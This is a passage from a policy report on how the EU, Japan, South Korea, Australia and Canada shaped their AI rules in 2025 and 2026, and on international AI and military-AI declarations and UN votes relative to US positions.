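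The United States still influenced the decision as a competitor. Draghi's report was largely about how far Europe had fallen behind the American economy, especially in technology, and European leaders worried that heavy regulation would widen the gap. The American tax reform of 1986 also spread through competition. GMF doubts that the AI Act explains much of Europe's lag, since many of its provisions had not yet taken effect, and points instead to fragmented capital markets and energy costs. Even if the leaders' belief about regulation was wrong, they could still have acted on it, and it did not come from Trump.

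### Answers to the four questions

The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, softened several duties and exempted machinery from direct coverage. It also banned two kinds of AI system and strengthened its central regulator.

The delay brought the EU closer to the light regulation that Washington favoured throughout the period, but the EU did not move towards the US position on frontier models. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the White House was still asking developers for voluntary access. The EU and the US both wanted to examine the strongest models, but only the EU could fine a company for refusing.

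The EU's desire to catch up with the American economy, late technical standards and pressure from European companies mattered more to the delay than American threats did. The threats probably did not cause the delay, though they may have made the Commission more willing to accept it in autumn 2025.

The changes are binding law, and reversing them would require a new proposal from the Commission and the approval of the Parliament and the member states. The delay is temporary, and unless the EU passes another law, most of the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, when Trump will still be in office.

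## AI laws in Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada

Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada all rely on the United States for their defence, and each has good reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Yet their AI policies differ, which suggests that American pressure did not largely determine them. Japan passed a law that requires very little of companies, South Korea brought a binding law into force, and Australia shelved the binding rules it had proposed. Canada, whose AI bill had lapsed, wrote a strategy for depending less on American technology.

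| Country | Main instrument | Duties on companies | Penalties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law, passed May 2025 | Cooperate with government measures | None | In force, with a national plan and guidelines |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | Label AI content; manage the risks of high-impact and very large systems | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with most fines on hold |
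| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | No new ones | Only those in existing laws | Mandatory guardrails on hold |
| Canada | AI for All strategy, June 2026 | None in the strategy, which promises privacy and online safety laws | None | No general AI law |

### Japan's promotion law

White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* explains that Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025 and included no fines. Most of the law's 28 articles are instructions to the government. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), requires the state to support research, provide shared computing facilities, train specialists and write a national AI plan. A headquarters of cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister, oversees this work. Only one article sets out duties for businesses. They should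 try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures.

The duty to cooperate has little force by itself. The government can issue guidelines, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise the companies involved. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that it may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. If a company's chatbot leaked patients' medical details, for example, officials could investigate, advise the company on how to fix the fault and perhaps name it publicly. They could fine it only under another law, such as a privacy law.

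Japan has long preferred soft law, guidance that the government expects companies to follow but courts will not enforce. It chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group wrote its voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The guidelines the government approved in December 2025 under the new law also carry no penalties.

In early 2024, however, the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. It changed its mind within about a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* traces the law to low rates of AI adoption and investment in Japan, and to a 2024 white paper that aimed to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". Japan therefore had this aim while Biden was still president. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, the cabinet sent its bill to parliament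 on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after Trump took office. Ministers could hardly have devised the law in response to him in that time, although his election in November may have made light rules easier to defend.

Japan's law conflicts with American policy on international rules. It commits the government to "actively participate in formulating international norms" and to write guidelines consistent with them. Two months after the law passed, the White House criticized the G7 and other bodies that produce such norms in its Action Plan.

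### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024 after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). It took effect on 22 January 2026.

Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. They must also label AI-generated images, video and audio that people could mistake for real ones. Operators of high-impact systems must plan for risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and keep records.

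Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce the risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the main criteria, which include training with more than 10^26 computing operations, using state-of-the-art technology and having a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the Korean duty will cover fewer models.

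South Korea was the first national government to impose this duty. Officials called it a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), but the EU's duties for the most powerful models began in August 2025, and California's safety law took effect three weeks before Korea's.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is only 30 million won, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if its annual revenue reaches one trillion won, among other possible triggers. For a company with that revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a general-purpose AI developer of the same size 3%, a thousand times as much.

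The science ministry has also put most of these fines on hold. For at least a year from January 2026, it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the law took effect, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

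Lee attributes the grace period mainly to domestic pressure. Korean businesses had asked for more time since early 2025, and one lawmaker wanted to postpone the law until 2029. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% still did not feel ready to comply in December 2025. Lee thinks the EU's difficulties with its own law also influenced the ministry. If so, the ministry was reacting to the debate in Europe rather than copying a decision, because it published its grace period plan on 12 November 2025, a week before the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

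Civil society groups thought the AI Basic Act was too weak even before the ministry suspended the fines. Lee gives the example of Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Under the Act, xAI would have had to label the pictures or risk a fine of about $20,000. The victims would have had to rely on Korea's separate laws against sexual deepfakes.

The ministry planned to set up a task force in February 2026 to consider revising the Act, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. In July, Lee still considered it an open question whether the grace period would be extended beyond January 2027.

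### American objections to the Korean law

American companies objected to the Act. OpenAI, Google and the Business Software Alliance met the ministry to ask for a flexible approach, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea faces industry pushback on AI Basic Act*. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for American technology companies, objected to the ministry's draft decree, which set out detailed rules under the law. CCIA (2025) listed it among measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues more narrowly that Korea should drop the computing threshold because computing power does not reliably predict risk.

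The US government focused on Korean rules other than the AI Basic Act. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (November 2025), the two countries promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services, including those on network fees and online platforms. The wording is broad enough to cover the AI Basic Act, but the fact sheet does not mention the act.

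On 31 March 2026 the US Trade Representative published its annual report on foreign trade barriers, with a chapter on Korea three pages longer than before. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) summarises the report's complaints: Korea had restricted bids for AI chips and cloud services to Korean companies, American cloud providers feared new security rules, and no company had received permission to export location data. The AI Basic Act is not among the complaints in this summary. The US Commerce Department's guide describes the Act as "flexible" and simply advises American exporters on how to comply.

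The Trump administration probably left the Act alone because it costs American companies little, whereas procurement rules lose them contracts. The United States had enough leverage that Korea would have found it hard to refuse a firm demand to change the Act. In the same fact sheet, Korea confirmed investments of $350 billion in return for a general tariff of 15% and lower tariffs on its cars, and the United States reaffirmed its commitment to keep troops in the country. The Act is therefore evidence that Washington did not insist on changes, but it gives little indication of whether Seoul could have resisted them.

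### The technology memoranda

In August 2025 Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told digital ministers from several Asian countries that "American AI is open for business" (Scott, 2025, *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*). In late October he signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea. Neither is legally binding, according to *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025). *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (White House, 2025) lists enabling the countries to "align regulatory and standards approaches" among the deals' purposes.

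The Japanese deal was an open request for alignment, but it required very little. In the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), the United States and Japan said they intended to work together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to understand each other's guidelines, with the goal of harmonising practices "as applicable". They committed no money, and either can leave by giving written notice.

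Japan's AI law was five months old by then and already innovation-friendly. *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that Korea also agreed to cooperate on an innovation-friendly framework. Korea's binding AI law took effect less than three months later.

Washington obtained one specific change when the governments agreed to refocus CAISI's partnerships with the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes on measurement and standards. Lutnick had redirected CAISI in a similar way that June, so the idea was probably American. But the change applied to joint projects and left the Japanese and Korean institutes free to do other work. The text agreed with Japan also kept the aim of better understanding advanced models.

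### Australia's shelved guardrails

Australia retreated from regulation more clearly than the other three countries. In 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-impact settings, after a consultation found that existing laws could not deal with the risks. The guardrails would have required companies that develop or use such systems to meet basic standards of fairness, accountability and transparency. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the plan "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a May 2025 reshuffle.

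That August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, added to the economic case against the guardrails by saying that AI-specific laws should be a last resort. Ayres told a technology conference that ministers would take their time and were "watching carefully the developments around the world" (Startup Daily, 2025). He may have been thinking of the United States, but Europe was then debating whether to pause the AI Act, which would have given him as good a reason to wait.

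The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. It decided to rely on existing laws, although Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* notes that it did not explicitly rule out an AI Act. Ayres said the guardrails were on hold while the government decided their future, according to Region (2025). In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), ministers wrote that they would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

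Australia still supported regulation in some areas. Ministers kept enforceable codes for online services and were considering further restrictions on apps that digitally undress people in photos. They also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have helped AI developers train on protected works.

The plan also included a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding and due to open in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Australia outlines national plan to help support an AI-enabled economy*. The institute's job is to test advanced models, track the harm AI does in practice, and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators keep the power to enforce the law. Australia had agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to join an international network of such institutes, so it was carrying out an earlier commitment. It also put "safety" in the institute's name in the same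 year that Britain and the United States removed the word from the names of theirs.

Critics attacked Australia's reliance on existing laws. Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls it a "structural gamble", because some risks affect privacy, employment, competition and national security at once. The ADM+S Centre points out that the government never explained why laws it had found inadequate under Husic were now enough. In February 2026 ministers also scrapped an expert advisory body that they had spent 15 months setting up.

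There is little evidence of American influence. The plan mentions an agreement to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, but does not connect it with the guardrails. American trade complaints about Australia concerned planned competition rules and laws that make platforms share revenue with local industries.

### Canada's turn to sovereignty

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the government introduced in 2022, would have regulated high-impact systems. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the session of Parliament. Mark Carney's government did not revive it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, soon said that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

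Trump forced Canada to change one technology policy. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Carney's government withdrew the tax within days. No comparable demand over an AI law has become public.

Carney launched a new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It includes more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). In the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ministers promised new laws on privacy and online safety, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. The strategy's section on protecting Canadians does not replace the lapsed bill.

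The government was much more ambitious about independence. It described Canada as "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and warned against dependence on "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). It allotted C$700 million to give smaller Canadian businesses affordable computing in Canada, and another C$500 million to a fund that could take stakes in Canadian AI companies. In its strategy, the government justified such stakes by pointing to France, Japan "and now the United States", so it was willing to copy US industrial policy to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States.

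Canada also looked for other partners. It had formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February 2026 and wanted to expand it into a wider coalition of middle powers. The strategy's list of partnerships covers Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East but omits the United States. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) describes the aim as reducing reliance on American technology giants.

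Some of Canada's reasons for the strategy were domestic. Only 12% of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. But Solomon wrote that Canadian sovereignty was "being deeply challenged", a year after Trump had repeatedly called for Canada to become the 51st American state. Trump very probably influenced the strategy by making dependence on the United States look dangerous.

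### Similar rules with different causes

*Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), published three days before Canada's strategy, described a "growing alignment" between American and foreign approaches to AI. Scott and Pan observed that other governments had turned from writing new rules to seeking growth, and attributed this to sluggish economies. On this explanation, the change is convergence rather than alignment, because the governments acted for domestic reasons.

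Japan and Australia both ended 2025 with voluntary guidance and no new fines. Japan had moved towards light rules before Trump took office, and then gave that approach a basis in law. Australia had been preparing binding rules and stopped after he took office, so American influence is at least possible there. But a change of minister and the economic argument against new laws can explain Australia's decision without any pressure from Washington. Comparing only the two countries' rules at the end of 2025 would not show that Australia had changed course after Trump took office.

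South Korea is the hardest case to explain by American coercion, which should work best on the most dependent allies. The country relies on American troops and was negotiating over tariffs throughout 2025, yet it is the only one of the four with binding duties for the largest models. The best counterargument is that the grace period made the law almost as light as Japan's in practice. But Korean companies had their own strong reasons to want that delay, and the ministry can start fining companies without new legislation.

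The US government seems to have cared more about sales than about safety rules. *Trump's Updated "Special Book* (St. Louis, 2026), by a critic of the administration, notes that the 2026 US trade report lists the EU's AI Act as a barrier but mostly targets other countries' attempts to build up their own AI industries. It includes Japan's subsidies among these, so Japan's light AI law did not protect it from complaints. The trade report also criticised Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud for the first time, according to *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (University of Georgia, 2026). Japan, South Korea and Australia all belong to Pax Silica, an American pact, but joining it did not settle how they regulated AI.

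### The four questions

What changed was a statute in Japan and South Korea, and the loss of a planned one in Australia and Canada.

Australia moved towards the US position of 2025 by putting its guardrails on hold. Canada moved towards it on regulation but away from it on buying American technology. South Korea moved away from it, but only slightly while most fines are on hold. Japan hardly moved because its rules were already light.

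Japan's choice of a light law, the passage of South Korea's Act and the lapse of Canada's bill all began or happened before Trump took office, so the United States did not cause them. It may have contributed to Australia's retreat, but the evidence for domestic causes is stronger. Its clearest effects were to change the focus of the Japanese and Korean institutes' work with CAISI and, against American wishes, to lead Canada to seek alternatives to American suppliers.

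Only South Korea's Act places specific, enforceable duties on AI companies. Japan's law binds the government far more than it binds business. Australia's plan and Canada's strategy are policy statements that a later government could replace without a vote in parliament.

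## The New Delhi summit, the United Nations and military AI

National AI laws are hard to compare because governments pass them at different times and for different reasons. International meetings make comparison easier because every government has to accept or reject the same text. On 5 February 2026, governments at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on military AI. On 12 February, the United Nations General Assembly voted to appoint a scientific panel on AI, and on 21 February a summit in New Delhi issued a general declaration. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia and South Korea supported all three, while the Trump administration supported only the New Delhi declaration.

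### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026), though several news reports misreported this as 88 countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea, China, Russia and the EU, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

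India wanted the summit to spread the benefits of AI to more countries. The signatories covered seven themes, which India called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. They mentioned a new tool or set of principles under most of the themes. The Trusted AI Commons, for instance, is a shared collection of benchmarks, technical tools and good practice that any country can adapt.

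The text placed almost no obligations on anyone. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) prints it in full, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories mostly "take note" of the new tools, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without approving it. They promise to respect national sovereignty and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a position close to the Trump administration's policy.

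They also left out most of what American officials had reportedly disliked in the Paris declaration a year earlier. They did not name the United Nations or use the word "governance". They discussed AI's demands on energy and natural resources, but as a reason to build efficient systems. The United States could therefore sign even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country rejected global governance of AI.

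Indian and other diplomats had settled this wording before the summit. The declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but it differs only in spelling and minor grammar from the draft that EU governments received on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft was already a revision, so an earlier one may have been stronger. No evidence has emerged of who asked for the softer language. India had a reason to want it, because a host usually hopes for as many signatures as possible, and Washington and Beijing both signed this text.

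### How the summits stopped discussing risk

The Paris signatories had already dropped the risk thresholds planned at Seoul, but they still praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In New Delhi, governments used neither "risk" nor "safety" in the text. They came closest when they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

Between 2023 and 2026, governments stopped naming the dangers together and setting themselves tasks to address them. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, saw the declaration as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures, but the companies' promises at Seoul and the G7's code of conduct were already voluntary.

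Britain's signature also casts doubt on its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. Britain had complained about the Paris text's treatment of global governance and national security, yet it signed the New Delhi text, which is weaker on both. The obvious difference is that the United States signed this time.

If Britain argued that the declaration contained nothing unclear to object to because it left out governance, that would imply that its objection in Paris was to the UN language, as Washington's was, and not to a lack of ambition. There would also still be no explanation for why Britain dropped its complaint about national security.

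### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can make rules. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

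The United States at first let both go ahead. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted their terms by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' record of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that American diplomats demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. They were willing to object alone, but they did not force a vote on AI, even though the White House had complained about the UN's work on AI in its Action Plan only a month before.

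The American position had hardened by February 2026. When the Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

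The United States opposed the panel. Its allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, along with Russia and China, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU, and Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea joined its statement. So did Ukraine, which had abstained only because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Britain's representative spoke separately and sought to make the panel more credible by urging its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

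The American complaint about regulation does not apply to a body that summarises research. A better argument would be that an official scientific assessment can provide a basis for rules, as the UN's first climate report did for the climate treaty of 1992. A government that rejects every global rule on AI therefore has some reason to stop the process at the assessment stage. But the United States acted too late to stop it and persuaded none of its main allies to help.

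### "Real-world harms"

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, gave a more careful explanation of the administration's view on 1 June 2026. He told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which he described as "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that the administration had not yet decided what to do about them.

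Helberg distinguished between institutions that stand above governments and direct cooperation between governments. Under his approach, American and British officials could warn each other about an AI-powered attack on a power station, but a UN agency could not tell American developers how to test their models. Many allies would happily accept the direct cooperation. Helberg's list was narrow and omitted the loss of human control over AI systems, which Britain had treated as a serious risk since 2023.

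The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States attended only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to Tanner and colleagues. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

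The panel presented its first report there. Its members found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. They also said that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. The lack of recommendations made the American warning about regulation look premature.

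An agreement on safety in Geneva faced obstacles besides American opposition. Consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI as their first priority, while most other groups, such as companies and charities, put safety first. Many poorer countries have few AI systems to regulate and want computing power, training and investment. Even if the United States had fully supported the UN process, most UN members might have preferred to talk about access. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate for later sessions.

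### Military AI in A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, neither power endorsed the declaration, *Pathways to Action*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from a Singaporean research school, notes that this was the first REAIM summit where neither endorsed the outcome.

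Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the declaration on the day. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that the signatories affirmed, in 20 principles, that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also called for risk assessments, thorough testing and proper training, and for sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Under these principles, an army that wanted software to pick targets from drone footage would first test it in realistic conditions, train the soldiers using it and make a particular commander answerable for each strike.

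More countries signed later. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Ukraine. Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members signed. The eight missing from the list are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

The declaration was not legally binding and was weaker than the experts advising the process had wanted. RSIS notes that the signatories left out three of the experts' five main recommendations, including a binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. But the declaration was more concrete than its predecessors, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on it, told Reuters that this made some governments uncomfortable. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared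 governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be safer if everyone used military AI with restraint, but fears being the only one to hold back.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe also contributed to the hesitation. Trump had been trying to annex Greenland that winter, and some governments were unsure what their relations with Washington would look like in a few months. This is some evidence that the United States affected the number of signatures. However, the delegates did not describe any American request to stay away, and a government worried about its alliance with Washington might equally have signed to strengthen its ties with other Europeans.

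### Votes on weapons at the General Assembly

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI in weapons and the military. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

The resolution on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution asked countries negotiating in Geneva to finish a draft text "with a view to future negotiations". A second resolution, on military AI in general, was sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea and arranged informal talks among governments. It passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States opposed it with the same countries except Belarus, which abstained. Poland and Turkey, which abstained on autonomous weapons, were the only other NATO members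 to oppose or abstain on either resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

In December 2024, when Biden was still president, a UN resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained, but several NATO members in eastern Europe did abstain, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Fewer NATO members withheld support in 2025, after Washington had turned against the resolution. The 2024 text created a new UN forum, so the eastern Europeans may have found the 2025 text easier to accept. Even so, alignment with the United States would have produced more abstentions. The comparison also suggests that the reluctance of some eastern members to sign in A Coruña had more to do with Russia's army on their borders than with Trump.

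Support held up the following year. A committee of all the members votes on the text before the full Assembly does. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 156 countries voted in favour at that stage in November 2025. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

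Britain did join the United States in voting against the third resolution, which demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The other opponents included France, Israel, Russia and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the danger that false or corrupted data could lead an AI-assisted command system into a mistaken launch.

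Britain was probably not following Washington in this vote. It has its own nuclear weapons and its own reasons for resisting outside conditions on them. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, including states that rarely agree with the United States. Germany, Japan and Canada, which have no nuclear weapons, did not vote against it.

The American votes also had less to do with AI than they may seem to, because Washington was voting against many UN texts at the time. On the same day, the United States and Israel were the only countries to oppose a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 countries supported. By then, American allies were used to disagreeing with Washington at the UN.

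### Where the United States could say no for everyone

Disagreeing in the General Assembly is easy because a majority can pass a resolution over a state's objection. Negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

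The Netherlands had chaired the talks on a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later, more than 70 had said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month all the members agreed on a version, though the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

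The members then met in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. About 100 countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, led them with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American diplomats preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough and raised procedural objections.

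The conference ended in a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. Experts have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted a clear mandate for a treaty, regretted the result. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites a diplomat at the talks who said that the military powers had created many obstacles but that a binding protocol remained possible.

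The United States got this result without having to win over its allies. Belgium and New Zealand openly worked for binding rules but had to accept a text without them. A consensus process can therefore produce an outcome the United States likes even when many of its allies disagree, and someone who read only the final document might mistake that outcome for convergence.

### Do allies leave Washington only when a text is strong?

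| Text | Result | United States | Did Britain take the same side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2025 | 164 to 6, 7 abstentions | Against | No |
| Military AI resolution, December 2025 | 167 to 5, 5 abstentions | Against | No |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 to 9, 44 abstentions | Against | Yes |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 45 signatories | Did not sign | No |
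| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions | Against | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 endorsements, later 91 | Signed | Yes |

Allies did not consistently side with the United States on weak texts and break with it on strong ones, although New Delhi and A Coruña fit that pattern. All six texts were weak in the sense that none created a legal duty, yet the United States rejected five of them. It opposed even a resolution that did little more than arrange informal talks. Most allies supported nearly every text, regardless of its strength.

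Only the American choice varied, and Washington signed when a text created no UN body and contained no specific commitments for its armed forces or companies. On this evidence, when the United States and its allies have all signed a text, that mainly shows that the drafters removed whatever Washington would have refused. It does not show that the allies no longer want the removed provisions, because many of the same governments supported some of them elsewhere in the same month.

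Britain's record is less predictable than that of Canada or South Korea. Like the United States, it refused to sign a vague text in Paris and then signed a vaguer one in New Delhi, but it also signed a more concrete one in A Coruña, which the United States did not. The A Coruña signature rules out a fixed policy of following Washington. It also fits Britain's claim to want practical commitments, although Britain's decisions at the two AI summits fit that claim badly.

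### Changes in position and their causes

The United States changed its position more than its allies did. Between 2024 and early 2026 it went from endorsing the military AI summits to staying out of them, and from accepting the UN panel to voting against it. Most allies kept supporting both, so their positions and the American one grew further apart. The AI summit series, however, moved towards the American position, because governments in New Delhi dropped the language on risk and global governance that earlier hosts had included.

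American influence on the New Delhi text is plausible but unproven. Everyone involved knew from the Paris summit what Washington would refuse, so if India wanted an American signature, it could have written the declaration accordingly without being asked. But India's own interest in access and growth would have led to a similar text. By contrast, the United States clearly contributed to the outcome of the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, although Russia and Israel did too, and any one of the three could have blocked a stronger mandate.

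None of these texts binds a government to change its AI policy. The scientific panel is the most durable result, since its members' terms run until February 2029, a few weeks after Trump is due to leave office. The weapons talks could still produce a binding protocol after 2028, but it would apply only to countries that joined it. The same allies were in a different position on the G20's principles of September 2026, because the United States, as host, had written the text under discussion.

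## Pax Silica and the export of American AI

The United States has had more success with allies on supply chains than on rules. By November 2026, the EU and 26 countries had joined Pax Silica, the State Department's pact on the minerals, machines and infrastructure that AI depends on. Britain, Germany, Australia and South Korea were members, although each had supported the UN's scientific panel that February despite American opposition.

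### Who holds which link

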